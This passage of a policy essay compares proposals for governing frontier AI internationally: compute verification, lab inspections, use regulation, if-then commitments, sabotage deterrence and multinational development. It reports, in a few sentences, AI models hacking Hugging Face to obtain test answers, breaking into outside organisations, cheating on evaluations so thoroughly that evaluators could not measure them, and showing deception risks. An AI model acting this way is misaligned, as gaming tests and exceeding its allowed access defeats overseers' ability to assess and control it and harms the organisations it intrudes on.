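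Baker answers that nuclear inspectors have worked close to sensitive equipment for decades. Hosts escort the inspectors and check their instruments. Under New START, a US-Russian arms treaty, soft covers over the front ends of missiles let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. The IAEA reported in 1998 that it had not had a substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970.

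A power meter outside the building is the nearest AI equivalent of those covers, because it could show that training was under way without revealing the model's code or data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data going into and out of a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. The records provide evidence of how the chips were used, but someone still has to judge whether that use was allowed. These methods could do a lot to protect secrets under a limit on training, but would do much less under a limit on research, which requires inspectors or their software to examine the work itself.

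Protecting secrets at declared sites also doesn't help find undeclared ones. Sceptics point out that a government could put a data centre with its own power supply in a bunker on a military base. They add that the great powers have spent decades learning to detect nuclear sites but have no comparable experience with AI training.

MIRI replies that large data centres are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find those with at least 10,000 H100s. How much this helps depends on the treaty's limit on training compute. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give other countries time to find it. The same cluster would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. A low limit leaves a wider margin of safety if everyone complies, but it is much harder to verify.

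### Would human auditors be enough?

The demand for verification now comes partly from the AI industry. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. A week later, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argued in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without new technology.

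Under Whole-Lab Inspection, a proposal published in AI Frontiers, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already keep much of this information, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. The inspectors could use AI systems to search it for possible violations.

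With this much access, inspectors could enforce rules that can't be enforced with a power meter. They could examine the jobs using the most computing power, limit how long AI systems work without supervision, and check which skills a company was trying to improve after a model's initial training. Choussat and Khoja think such inspections might be enough for many years while engineers developed better tools. The inspections would also give governments the limited early system that Baker recommends.

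They accept that companies would become transparent to a rival country's auditors, but argue that determined governments can steal the companies' secrets anyway. Researchers change jobs and discuss their work widely, and spies can bribe employees or hack computers. To find hidden projects, governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

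The argument about secrets is the weaker part of the case. Even if companies protect their methods badly, governments might not agree to share those methods, and if the agreement collapsed, each country would keep what its inspectors had learned. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads by hand. Those inspectors were not allowed to see how the warheads worked, but Whole-Lab Inspection would reveal how the models work.

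Sales records would not reveal every hidden project. They show who bought a chip but not where a smuggler later took it, and MIRI estimates that smugglers have already moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

The proposal is much better at monitoring the companies themselves. A large company would struggle to conceal a major training run from auditors who sat beside its staff and read its logs every day. Whole-Lab Inspection therefore looks workable for a slowdown among a few known companies in two countries, if both governments will accept the loss of secrecy. It would do far less to verify a worldwide ban that applied to every cluster of more than 16 chips, because most owners of such clusters would not be AI companies with auditors on site.

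## What do the critics propose instead?

Most critics of an AI treaty modelled on the NPT still want some rules. Some would regulate how people use AI and leave its development largely alone. Others would restrain the most dangerous development through agreed tests or threats of sabotage instead of a bargain over chips. Several researchers would rather have countries build advanced AI together, so that fewer of them depend on the United States or China.

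### Standards for how people use AI

Horowitz and Kahn point out that regulators already oversee almost everything people might do with AI. Agencies that check consumer products, bank loans and new weapons could add AI to their existing work. For international rules, they recommend copying institutions that make widely available technologies safe to use. They name the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union, the US Food and Drug Administration and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea.

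These institutions work differently. ICAO sets safety standards that governments write into national law. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies so that countries' signals don't interfere with each other. The law of the sea sets out what states may do in different waters. The FDA is much stricter. It keeps a new medicine off the market until the maker has shown that it is safe and works. Under rules like the FDA's, an AI company would need permission for every major release, which goes further than the early stages of Belfield's chip agreement.

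Afina and Lewis, whose article for Chatham House rejected the nuclear model, also like the FDA's approach. Companies would release a product in stages, submit to audits and assess its direct and indirect effects. Afina and Lewis would add an international agency like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments, so that negotiators start from the same evidence. They suggest that the ITU could do this work, because it regularly revises its rules at the World Radiocommunication Conference. But that conference meets only every three or four years. Over four years, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 81 if it drops threefold each year, and by about 1,300 if it drops sixfold. Any compute figure in the rules would be badly out of date before the next meeting.

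All these schemes would mainly bind the companies that sell or use AI. In return, the companies would gain customers' trust and, where countries recognised one another's standards, easier access to foreign markets. Regulators would find breaches through audits, accident reports and complaints, as they do with medicines and aircraft.

Rules of this kind avoid most of the objections to an NPT for AI. They do not depend on withholding technology, so smuggled chips and downloaded models matter less. A regulator can approve a model for reading X-rays and forbid its use for choosing military targets, so nobody has to decide whether the model as a whole is safe. Inspectors can examine a product on sale without entering a secret data centre.

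The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, however, that regulating uses can be as onerous as regulating models, and often much more so. A rule for developers affects a few companies, while rules for uses could require every hospital, bank and school that adopts a model to show compliance.

A more serious gap is that AI can do harm before anyone puts it to an approved use. OpenAI was still testing its models' cyber skills in July 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. In *Access is Not Safety*, an essay for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. An agency that approves products for sale would have had no role in any of these incidents.

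MIRI expects a catastrophe if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with current methods, so in its view rules on how AI is used come too late. Horowitz and Kahn can reasonably leave this danger out only if superintelligence is as doubtful as they think.

### A binding core copied from bank regulation

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) tries to close this gap with a few binding rules. He models them on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments left most banking rules to each country but agreed common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global system. Those banks must hold extra capital, accept closer supervision and plan for their own collapse. Regulators identify them using both measurements, such as size, and judgements, such as how hard a bank would be to replace.

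| Layer | What it covers | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Binding core | Loss of control, and misuse for biological, cyber or military harm | Developers of models above a threshold, in every member state |
| Technical cooperation | Shared tests, incident reports and model documentation | Those who volunteer |
| National discretion | Deployment, content, data and industrial policy | Nobody outside the country |

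The core would apply to a model only if its training compute exceeded a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and it showed abilities well beyond those of earlier models. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold at fixed intervals. The same rules would cover American, Chinese and European models, so the plan avoids the NPT's two classes of states.

Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject binding rules unless the same agreement gives them access to AI. Many people in the Global South believe that suppliers never delivered what Article IV of the NPT promised, so he wants this help funded and delivered early. It would pay for adapting open models to local languages, farming and health care. It would also support regional computing centres and open models such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities developed. Once a country had downloaded a model, no government could cut off its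 access to it.

That makes the offer more credible than O'Keefe's but leaves suppliers with little to take back if a country breaks the rules. A free model that anyone can modify could also make the misuse that the core is meant to prevent easier. The threshold avoids this conflict only as long as models below it are fairly harmless. The core would not cover models below the threshold, however capable, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

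The plan is weakest on finding breaches, because it creates no inspection body. The banking precedent is also less helpful than it seems. The Basel Committee, which writes the international bank standards, has no legal authority over governments. Its standards work because national supervisors enforce them and can read a bank's accounts. Supervisors would have no such records of a secret training run.

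### Early limits on nuclear and biological uses

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in the magazine Arms Control Today, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) focus on a narrower set of dangers. They call for limits on AI in nuclear and biological work before governments and laboratories come to depend on it. In April 2026 their research centre brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies to Pacific Grove, California. The organisers later published seven principles, including one that would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control and another that would have AI developers help assess risks in advance.

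Shaw and colleagues are mostly concerned with dangers that fall between human extinction and a terrorist building a bomb. For example, AI might help a technically advanced state overcome the last obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, or convince a leader that they had a brief chance to strike first.

The principles are not legally binding. Companies that follow them gain an early say in rules that governments might otherwise write in a hurry after a crisis. Breaches would become known mainly if a company disclosed them or existing weapons inspectors noticed them. AI could help the inspectors by picking out changes in satellite images of sensitive sites.

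The process doesn't try to stop AI from spreading, so it avoids the objection that AI spreads too fast. But it depends on the goodwill of companies, and Shaw and colleagues themselves say that many companies do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. The process is named after the 1975 Asilomar conference, held at the same place, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. The US government then made similar precautions a condition of its research grants, but frontier AI companies do not depend on grants. Diplomats have not filled this gap either, and at the 2026 NPT Review Conference negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft text.

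### Stopping when a test finds danger

Some critics of chip controls would restrain development itself, but only when there was evidence of danger. Hatz and her co-author argue for a broader idea of nonproliferation that targets dangerous capabilities instead of hardware. Their example is the if-then commitment. For instance, if tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer might have to stop work until safeguards reliably prevented this.

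Such commitments would bind every state or company that made them, including those leading in AI. In exchange, each could keep developing AI until a test found one of the agreed dangers. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact of this kind between the two countries, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained, but the pact would not require trust.

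If-then commitments avoid the NPT's division into two classes and need no export cartel. But they depend heavily on telling dangerous models from safe ones, and the evidence from the summer of 2026 is mixed on whether testers can do this. Testers can find warning signs. Britain's AI Security Institute saw alarming behaviour from Claude Mythos 5 during cyber testing, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that the institute had never before seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But they also report that one of OpenAI's models cheated so much on tests that METR, an independent evaluator, could not reliably measure its abilities.

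A commitment tied to a test score is of little use if the model can distort the score. Governments could partly avoid this by also tying commitments to certain events, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. Such an event is harder to dispute than a score, but it would trigger the commitment only after the model had escaped.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object in *Superintelligence Strategy* that armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking. Even with better tests, each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and so would continue itself.

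### Would both rivals rather hold back?

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, take a more hopeful view. They argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether this is true depends on how each government rates the possible outcomes. Suppose one government rates them as follows, with higher numbers being better:

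| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 6 | 2 |

This government would rather hold back together than race alone, perhaps because it fears losing control of what it builds. If its rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one third. Inspections could raise p above that level by showing each side what the other is doing.

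If the government rates winning alone at 12 instead of 6, racing is better whatever its rival does, and inspections cannot change that. The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is largely about this number. They expect at least some governments to abandon caution for a chance at a lasting monopoly on power.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. If China rated such a slowdown at 5 instead of 10, racing would again always be better for it. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal, which would lower China's rating for racing. A deal that let China catch up could also raise its rating for restraint.

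Martin and Kelly's model, in Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), relies on constraints that each country can verify and report and that independent auditors can check. It would bind the two leading powers first, protecting each from a race it does not want. But the objection about verification still applies, because countries that both want restraint can still disagree about how much inspection to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only on how many inspections to allow each year. That summer, the two governments settled for a treaty that let underground tests continue.

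### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence will try to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds, because the state's survival is at risk whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, and a rival that controlled one might be able to dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their proposal does not rely on governments to choose restraint or keep promises.

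They expect a state to begin with the least violent methods and escalate if those fail:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and learn how its project works.
2. Hackers or bribed employees secretly spoil a training run, so that the finished model is disappointing.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
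5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and still would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. The researchers also propose some cooperation to strengthen the standoff. Governments would explain in advance what they would do at each step, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. The threat of attack would also give each side a reason to admit inspectors, who could show that a data centre was only running ordinary services.

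Under this alternative, no state has to sign an agreement. Fear of attack restrains the great powers. The arrangement protects them from a rival's monopoly but does not promise them technology. Intelligence agencies find breaches, with help from inspectors where rivals let them in.

The strategy reserves nonproliferation for terrorist groups and small pariah states, because threats may not deter them. Governments would track AI chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and have AI companies screen out malicious users, much as firms that make DNA to order check for known pathogens. The great powers in the NPT shared this aim, so they could cooperate on it while remaining rivals. Keeping dangerous AI from these groups and states is also more achievable than keeping it from another great power, though tracking chips does not stop a terrorist group from downloading a dangerous open-weight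 model.

Deterrence does not require persuading great powers to accept equal limits, but governments must still decide what to forbid. From the outside, a bid for dominance may look much like a commercial training run, and a government would have to tell them apart quickly, often from stolen information. Hidden data centres are at least as much of a problem as they would be under a treaty, because a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found.

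The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because a country that started a nuclear war could expect to be destroyed, while one that started a forbidden AI project might lose only the project. Suppose a rival had an 80 percent chance of finding and wrecking the project in time. A government would still gain on average from trying if it valued success at more than four times its loss from sabotage. A government that expected to dominate the world if it succeeded would accept those odds. Sabotage could still physically stop the project, but peace would then depend on repeated attacks rather than the threat of them.

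Such attacks have already caused wider harm. In June 2026 large data centres in the Gulf were attacked because they supported one side's military operations. Stauffacher says the outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. Building data centres in remote places keeps attacks away from populated areas, but it doesn't protect people elsewhere who depend on the centres' services.

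Patell and Guest argue that the United States should reduce the danger of preventive attacks on American AI projects by demonstrating restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same danger to keep the peace. They acknowledge that the standoff cannot last indefinitely and want states to use it to build up inspections, so their strategy postpones the verification problem without solving it.

### A partnership of middle powers

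The alternatives so far have mostly concerned limits, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China build frontier AI together. Published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, it calls these countries "bridge powers", meaning states with substantial AI talent, data and chips but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries together had 79,000.

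Abecassis and colleagues think that if such countries adopt foreign AI, its owners can cut them off, copy their data or raise the price, but that if they avoid it, they may fall behind economically and militarily. Few could afford to develop leading AI alone. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. A model needs to be trained only once, however many people use it, so countries can save a great deal by sharing the cost of training.

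Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff. They would get guaranteed access to the resulting models and a say in how those models were built, though their usage rights could depend on how much they contributed. The planned European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, would supply some of the computing power. If the chips matched H100s, one such site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 12 days at the rate MIRI assumes.

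The blueprint also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure makes recruitment sound easier than it would be, because it includes people who were born elsewhere but already work for American companies.

Hatz, a co-author of the blueprint, made the case again with Andersson Lipcsey after the American cut-off of June 2026. Only ten days before the cut-off, the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had gained access to Claude Mythos 5, which could help them find flaws in critical software. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue that access alone does not make a model safe. Developers decide during training whether to reward honesty and how to correct bad behaviour, and customers have no say.

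They see distributed training as a way to make the partnership practical, because it lets data centres in several countries work on the same training run, so no single site needs all the chips or electricity. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon power and researchers, while other countries contributed more computing power. But nobody has yet demonstrated the newest distributed training methods at the scale of the largest models. Sharing chips also doesn't increase the total number available, and Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States.

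A partnership does not have to stop AI from spreading, decide which models to forbid or inspect rivals, as an arms control agreement would, so the objections on those points don't apply to it. It can inspect its own laboratories, though the blueprint does not set safety limits for inspectors to enforce. But a partnership would spread frontier AI to more countries, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that it would not favour safety by default. If the main danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, one more well-funded developer could make the race worse.

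The partnership would not end dependence on Washington either. The blueprint assumes continued access to advanced chips, most of which come from American companies. The US government can stop chip exports, just as it can withdraw a model in ten days, although the partnership could keep using the chips it already had.

Distributed training could also weaken the sabotage strategy. If one training run is spread across data centres in five countries, a rival may have to attack sites in all five to destroy it.

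### Catching up and slowing down together

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal that combines shared progress with a deliberate delay. It presents the plan as a detailed story about the future so that readers can look for where it would fail. In the story, the United States and China make the deal in 2029, AI then advances more slowly, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Meanwhile, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

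The deal in *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* begins with a pause in all new training while governments negotiate, and each country declares its computing infrastructure. According to *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, both governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check. They would also track down existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect.

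Training would then resume under "total research transparency". Companies would publish the architectures, training methods and safety techniques they used at the frontier, while data centres that served customers could stay private. This would let everyone learn from each other's safety research and object to dangerous experiments. The deal would forbid using AI systems to improve AI so fast that superintelligence arrived within a few years.

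The last element resembles MAIM, except that the two sides would build it into the agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that would let each country destroy computing power the other had added since the deal, so a country that broke the agreement would lose those gains. AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Plan A would bind the United States and China first and then the rest of the world. Countries behind the frontier would get access to the leaders' methods, far more than any chip supplier has offered them. This access answers Salib's point about second place and much of the complaint about two classes of states. Auditors and published research would expose most breaches at known sites.

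*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes open AI research but objects that the plan has almost no procedure for making decisions, though it explains in detail how governments would see all the computing and how each could destroy the other's. If American officials thought a new training method was safe and Chinese officials did not, the plan would not settle whose view prevailed. A more favourable review, *Total research transparency would be nice*, treats transparency as the main way to decide the rules. Shared evidence would help, but two governments can read the same experiment and still want different things. MIRI's agreement addresses this by requiring both countries to approve training in the disputed range.

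Publishing the research creates another problem. MIRI would restrict research because better methods make a dangerous model easier to build. Plan A would give those methods to everyone, including a group with a hidden cluster. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP in 2029 and the requirement falls threefold each year, as it has recently by some estimates. After 11 years it would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in around four days, and no auditor could expect to find every cluster that small.

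The decline might slow long before then, and by 2040 many companies would have much more capable systems that could help defend against a rogue one. But the plan works only if those defences improve faster than secret projects do. The *Executive summary* itself warns that a longer pause increases the risk that someone builds superintelligence in secret.

After helping to write Plan A, Lifland and colleagues suggested in August 2026 that it might be better to take a smaller first step, starting with American regulation and extending it abroad later. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. American regulation would not need China's consent, but China's own research would continue, so the United States would give up part of its lead in the hope of a deal.
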